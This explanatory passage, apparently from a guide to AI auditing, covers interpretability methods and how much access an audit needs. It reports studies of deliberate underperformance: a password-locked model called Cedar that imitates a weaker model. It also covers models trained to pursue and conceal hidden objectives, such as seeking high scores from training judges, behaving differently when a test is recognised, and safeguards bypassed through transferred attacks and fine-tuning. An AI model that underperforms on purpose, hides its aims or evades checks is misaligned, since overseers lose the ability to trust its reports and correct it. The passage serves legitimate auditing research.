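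The method is harder to apply to agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's staff. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

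Real conversations are a poor place to look for a catastrophic failure that occurs in only one of every 10 million. A developer worried about such a failure also needs to search for it with adversarial inputs, even though this search cannot measure how often the failure will occur.

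## Examining the internals, and comparing kinds of access on the same models

A tester with a copy of the model can look for evidence that queries can't provide. To test the earlier claim that a signal for beginners affects the wording of posts about money, the tester can look for the signal in the activations, then change it and see whether the wording changes.

The old log is still useful at this stage. If it holds the complete input, the tester can run the model over a logged post and recompute the activations behind every token, apart from small rounding differences. Months later, the tester could still examine the computation that produced post 14,212 without making the model write it again.

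### Four methods and the questions they answer

| Method | Question | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Do the activations contain this information? | Activations, and inputs with known labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts are active here? | Activations from a large amount of text, or an autoencoder that someone has already trained on the model |
| Activation patching | Does this activation affect the output? | The ability to change activations during a run |
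| Attribution graph | Through which steps does the input affect the output? | Weights, activations and gradients |

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose inputs are activations. To find the beginner signal, the tester collects messages from known beginners and experts, runs the model on them and records the activations h at one layer. The probe can be a logistic regression like the one in the Gemini project, except that its weights multiply activations. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and the constant is −1. Activations of 3 and 1 give a total of 4 and a 98% probability that the writer is a beginner, while activations of 1 and 2 give a total of −1 and a probability of 27%.

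A probe that works on new messages shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe might work only because beginners choose different words from experts, since almost any network's activations reflect the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that could partly separate positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted their emotions. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network to see how much of the result depends on training.

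Probes find only what the tester thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which earlier served to find patterns in text, can suggest concepts that the tester had not considered. It approximates the activations as a sum of features:

ĥ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the pattern of activations for feature i, and f_i ≥ 0 is the feature's strength. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i. The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. People or language models then name each feature after reading the texts in which it is strongest. These names need checking too, because researchers have found apparently meaningful features in untrained networks.

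Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the method as three runs. The tester first runs the model on the original prompt, then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, and saves the activations. In the third run, the tester repeats one of these runs but replaces a chosen activation with its value from the other. Putting the altered value into the original run tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour, while putting the original value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

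Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied patching to questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is France, into a run on the full question. The model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small models, patching made the intermediate answer more probable than the correct one on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did. But patching in activations from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

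The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing them with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they apparently carried no information about the particular city, even though the model depended on them.

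Patching every activation separately takes too long in a large model, so testers can estimate the effects using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. If an activation is 2 and each unit of it adds 0.3 to the score for an answer, removing it should lower the score by about 0.6. An attribution graph uses such estimates to map how features influence one another and the answer to one prompt. The tester then checks the map by intervening. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which used such a graph to find 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B connected with *The Lion King*. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 24%, compared with 91% after removing 18 random neurons.

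### A strong model that imitated a weak one

A 2025 contest held by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators shows how internal evidence can separate two explanations of the same outputs. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team that did not know how they were made tried to identify which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

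To make one model, Cedar, the red team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate a version with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to match the smaller model's full next-token probabilities, which made the imitation closer than copying its text would have. Cedar performed at nearly its full ability when a certain password came before the system prompt.

Without the password, a low score could mean either that Cedar was unable to do better or that it had an ability its answers did not show. One question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included a couch and four chairs. Cedar answered 8, and the small model made a similar mistake, answering 6. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11.

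The blue team began with the transcripts and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's. It then tried different system prompts, which raised Cedar's scores less than they raised the scores of two honest models. It estimated a 25% probability that Cedar was sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Linear probes suggested the opposite. The blue team had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to play an honest character from its activations when it was told to play a dishonest one. On many of the tests, Cedar's dishonesty scores were higher than both its own scores in ordinary conversation and those of an honest reference model. No other model showed this pattern as consistently. But the blue team could not be sure what the probes were measuring, and did not rely on them.

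After the game, the researchers compared Cedar's probe scores with and without the password. The scores were higher without it, even among equally correct answers. Both runs used the same weights, so the red team's fine-tuning alone could not explain the difference. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, because the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well.

In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. Its decisive test was to fine-tune Cedar repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task, then measure Cedar's accuracy on the whole set. One solution can't teach a weak model to answer hundreds of difficult science questions, but it might be enough to stop a strong model from imitating a weak one. Cedar's accuracy rose above the level it reached with the password, and the blue team raised its probability that Cedar was imitating a weaker model to 96%.

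This test also has false positives. One solution raised the honest reference model's accuracy on some reasoning tasks by ten percentage points, perhaps because it showed the model how to approach them. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being deliberately trained to.

### One computation, many descriptions

With a full copy of a model, a tester can see exactly what it computes for any input. But nobody can use billions of multiplications as an explanation, and more than one shorter description may fit them.

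Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be calculated as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". In this network, they found 85 error-free circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

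They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity.

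Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. To stop the account's insults, a tester could use any explanation that identifies an effective change. They also acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, where the problem might be less severe.

Yavuz's results suggest that it occurs in language models. When patching all 12 neurons changed the model's preferred answer, he tested every smaller group of them. In 17 of 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. In these cases, finding one group that changes the answer doesn't show that its neurons are the only ones that can.

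Different circuits might still capture parts of the same computation. Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

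*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small on a single language task. Mahale varied the settings of a circuit-finding program across choices from published research, then converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. The circuits also agreed in function barely more than expected by chance.

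Some of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. With size held constant and only the layers counted, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The program had therefore found something real, but two auditors using it could still give contradictory accounts.

The two studies do not directly conflict, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale mainly varied the method. Together they suggest that a tester should repeat an analysis with other reasonable settings before claiming to have located a behaviour. It is safer to claim only how the insult rate changes when the tester replaces a particular activation with a particular value on a given set of inputs, because that question has only one correct answer.

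### What output statistics reveal about GPT-2

*How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* describes an informal experiment on how much of a network's internal state can be predicted from its outputs. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written work, and the experiment covers only GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The author ran 100 texts through the model and calculated the variance and skewness of the logits at each token, along with the entropy of the resulting probabilities. The author then used these three statistics to predict the first principal component of each layer's activations, which is the direction in which the activations vary most.

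The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was about 0.36 in the earliest layers and 0.65 near the end. An increase is unsurprising, since the last layers directly produce the logits. The post describes 0.65 as recovering about 40% of the variance, but a rank correlation measures only how well the predictions order the values.

The method would not help a tester who has only text, because it needs all the logits at every step, and fitting the predictions requires the real activations. Even with both, it recovers one direction out of the 768 in each layer of GPT-2, which reveals very little about what the network computes.

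### Finding planted behaviour with different kinds of access

The best way to compare kinds of access is to give different testers different access to the same model, when someone else already knows what they are trying to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in training, even where this conflicted with what users wanted, and to conceal that objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while a fourth could only query the model.

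Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*), and the team that failed was the only one limited to queries. The result is only suggestive, because it rests on a single team with that restriction. It also doesn't show whether the weights mattered more than the training data, because the successful teams had both.

AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviours mentioned earlier, allows far more repetition. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language-model judge found the right answer among them. The agent could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one further tool.

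| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| 50 transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

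The three most successful tools need no access to the internals, but they need more control over the input than most chat services allow. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a tool made the target write a user's message, the target often invented someone from Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped.

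Internal tools helped with some models. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But two of the helper-model tools raised the figure to 15. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly not to confess.

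These figures depend on both what the tools could reveal and how well one agent used them. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. Every planted behaviour also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer internal traces than ordinary training does.

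In the sandbagging contest, the blue team had 160 hours of work in the first phase to study transcripts, query the models and use probes. It had another 80 hours in the second phase, when it could also train the models. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After first phase | After second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
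| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would average two and a half correct. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. Yew was the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a larger model to perform better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for concealment.

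Oak failed security challenges when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, and did better when they had two-space indentation. The blue team ran out of time to train it on those tasks. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, though the two-space format raised it by only 13. Training can therefore expose sandbagging but overstate how far the model was performing below its ability.

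No one in these three studies worked only from a fixed set of outputs. The nearest equivalent was the blue team's analysis of transcripts, and its success depended on how hard the red team had tried to defeat it. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team used transcripts to identify one of two sandbaggers and wrongly accused none of the honest models. In the main contest, it found nothing about Cedar in the transcripts, and some honest models looked suspicious. One automated reader decided that Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% was so close to half that it might be deliberate.

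AuditBench's transcripts did not help its agent on average either, though they did help it find behaviour that develops over a conversation. For example, the agent found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But agents that read the summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions, and often pursued unproductive ideas from the transcripts.

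Queries probably worked better in AuditBench than in the sandbagging contest because the planted behaviours were easier to trigger. Most AuditBench behaviours appear in response to inputs that an investigator might think of, such as a question about a particular law. Cedar's ability appeared only after an obscure password, which ordinary conversation would not have revealed.

### How much access an audit needs

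Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss important problems. There are too many possible inputs to try, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter.

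Their best evidence concerns attacks and fine-tuning. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find inputs that got past the safeguards of open-weight models, then trying the same inputs on the commercial models. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove most of a model's safety training, which exposes abilities that ordinary queries do not reach. Cedar later provided a clear example of an ability that training revealed but prompting did not.

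Casper and colleagues also suggest that a model's internals could provide evidence that it lacks a problem. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to flatter users according to their politics. This would be stronger evidence than a set of fair-looking answers. But the failure of a linear probe alone would not show that every classifier would fail, because the model might store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

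"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For the account with 20,000 posts, an auditor would need this kind of access to find the software that adds a combative instruction when the account answers the operator's opponents. Studying the model's weights wouldn't reveal the list of opponents, because the list is kept in that software.

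*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query (black-box) access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system. The same test works on any kind of model, an auditor can repeat it easily, and the developer reveals less than it would by sharing the weights. The paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its answers reflect only the inputs the auditor chose.

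AuditBench is now the best evidence for this side, because its most successful tools used only queries. Mahale's results also support it. Two auditors who measure how often a model gives investment advice on the same inputs should get similar rates, whereas two who describe its circuits may contradict each other. Casper and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that some of the most effective attacks came from people writing prompts by hand.

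The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. One treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have, and the other argues that it is not enough for a rigorous audit. Both claims can be true, and the remaining question is which risks justify the drawbacks of stronger access.

One drawback of giving auditors access to a model's internals is that someone could steal or leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could let auditors run internal tests remotely, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights. An auditor with similar fine-tuning access to Cedar could have trained it on one correct solution and discovered its hidden ability while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.
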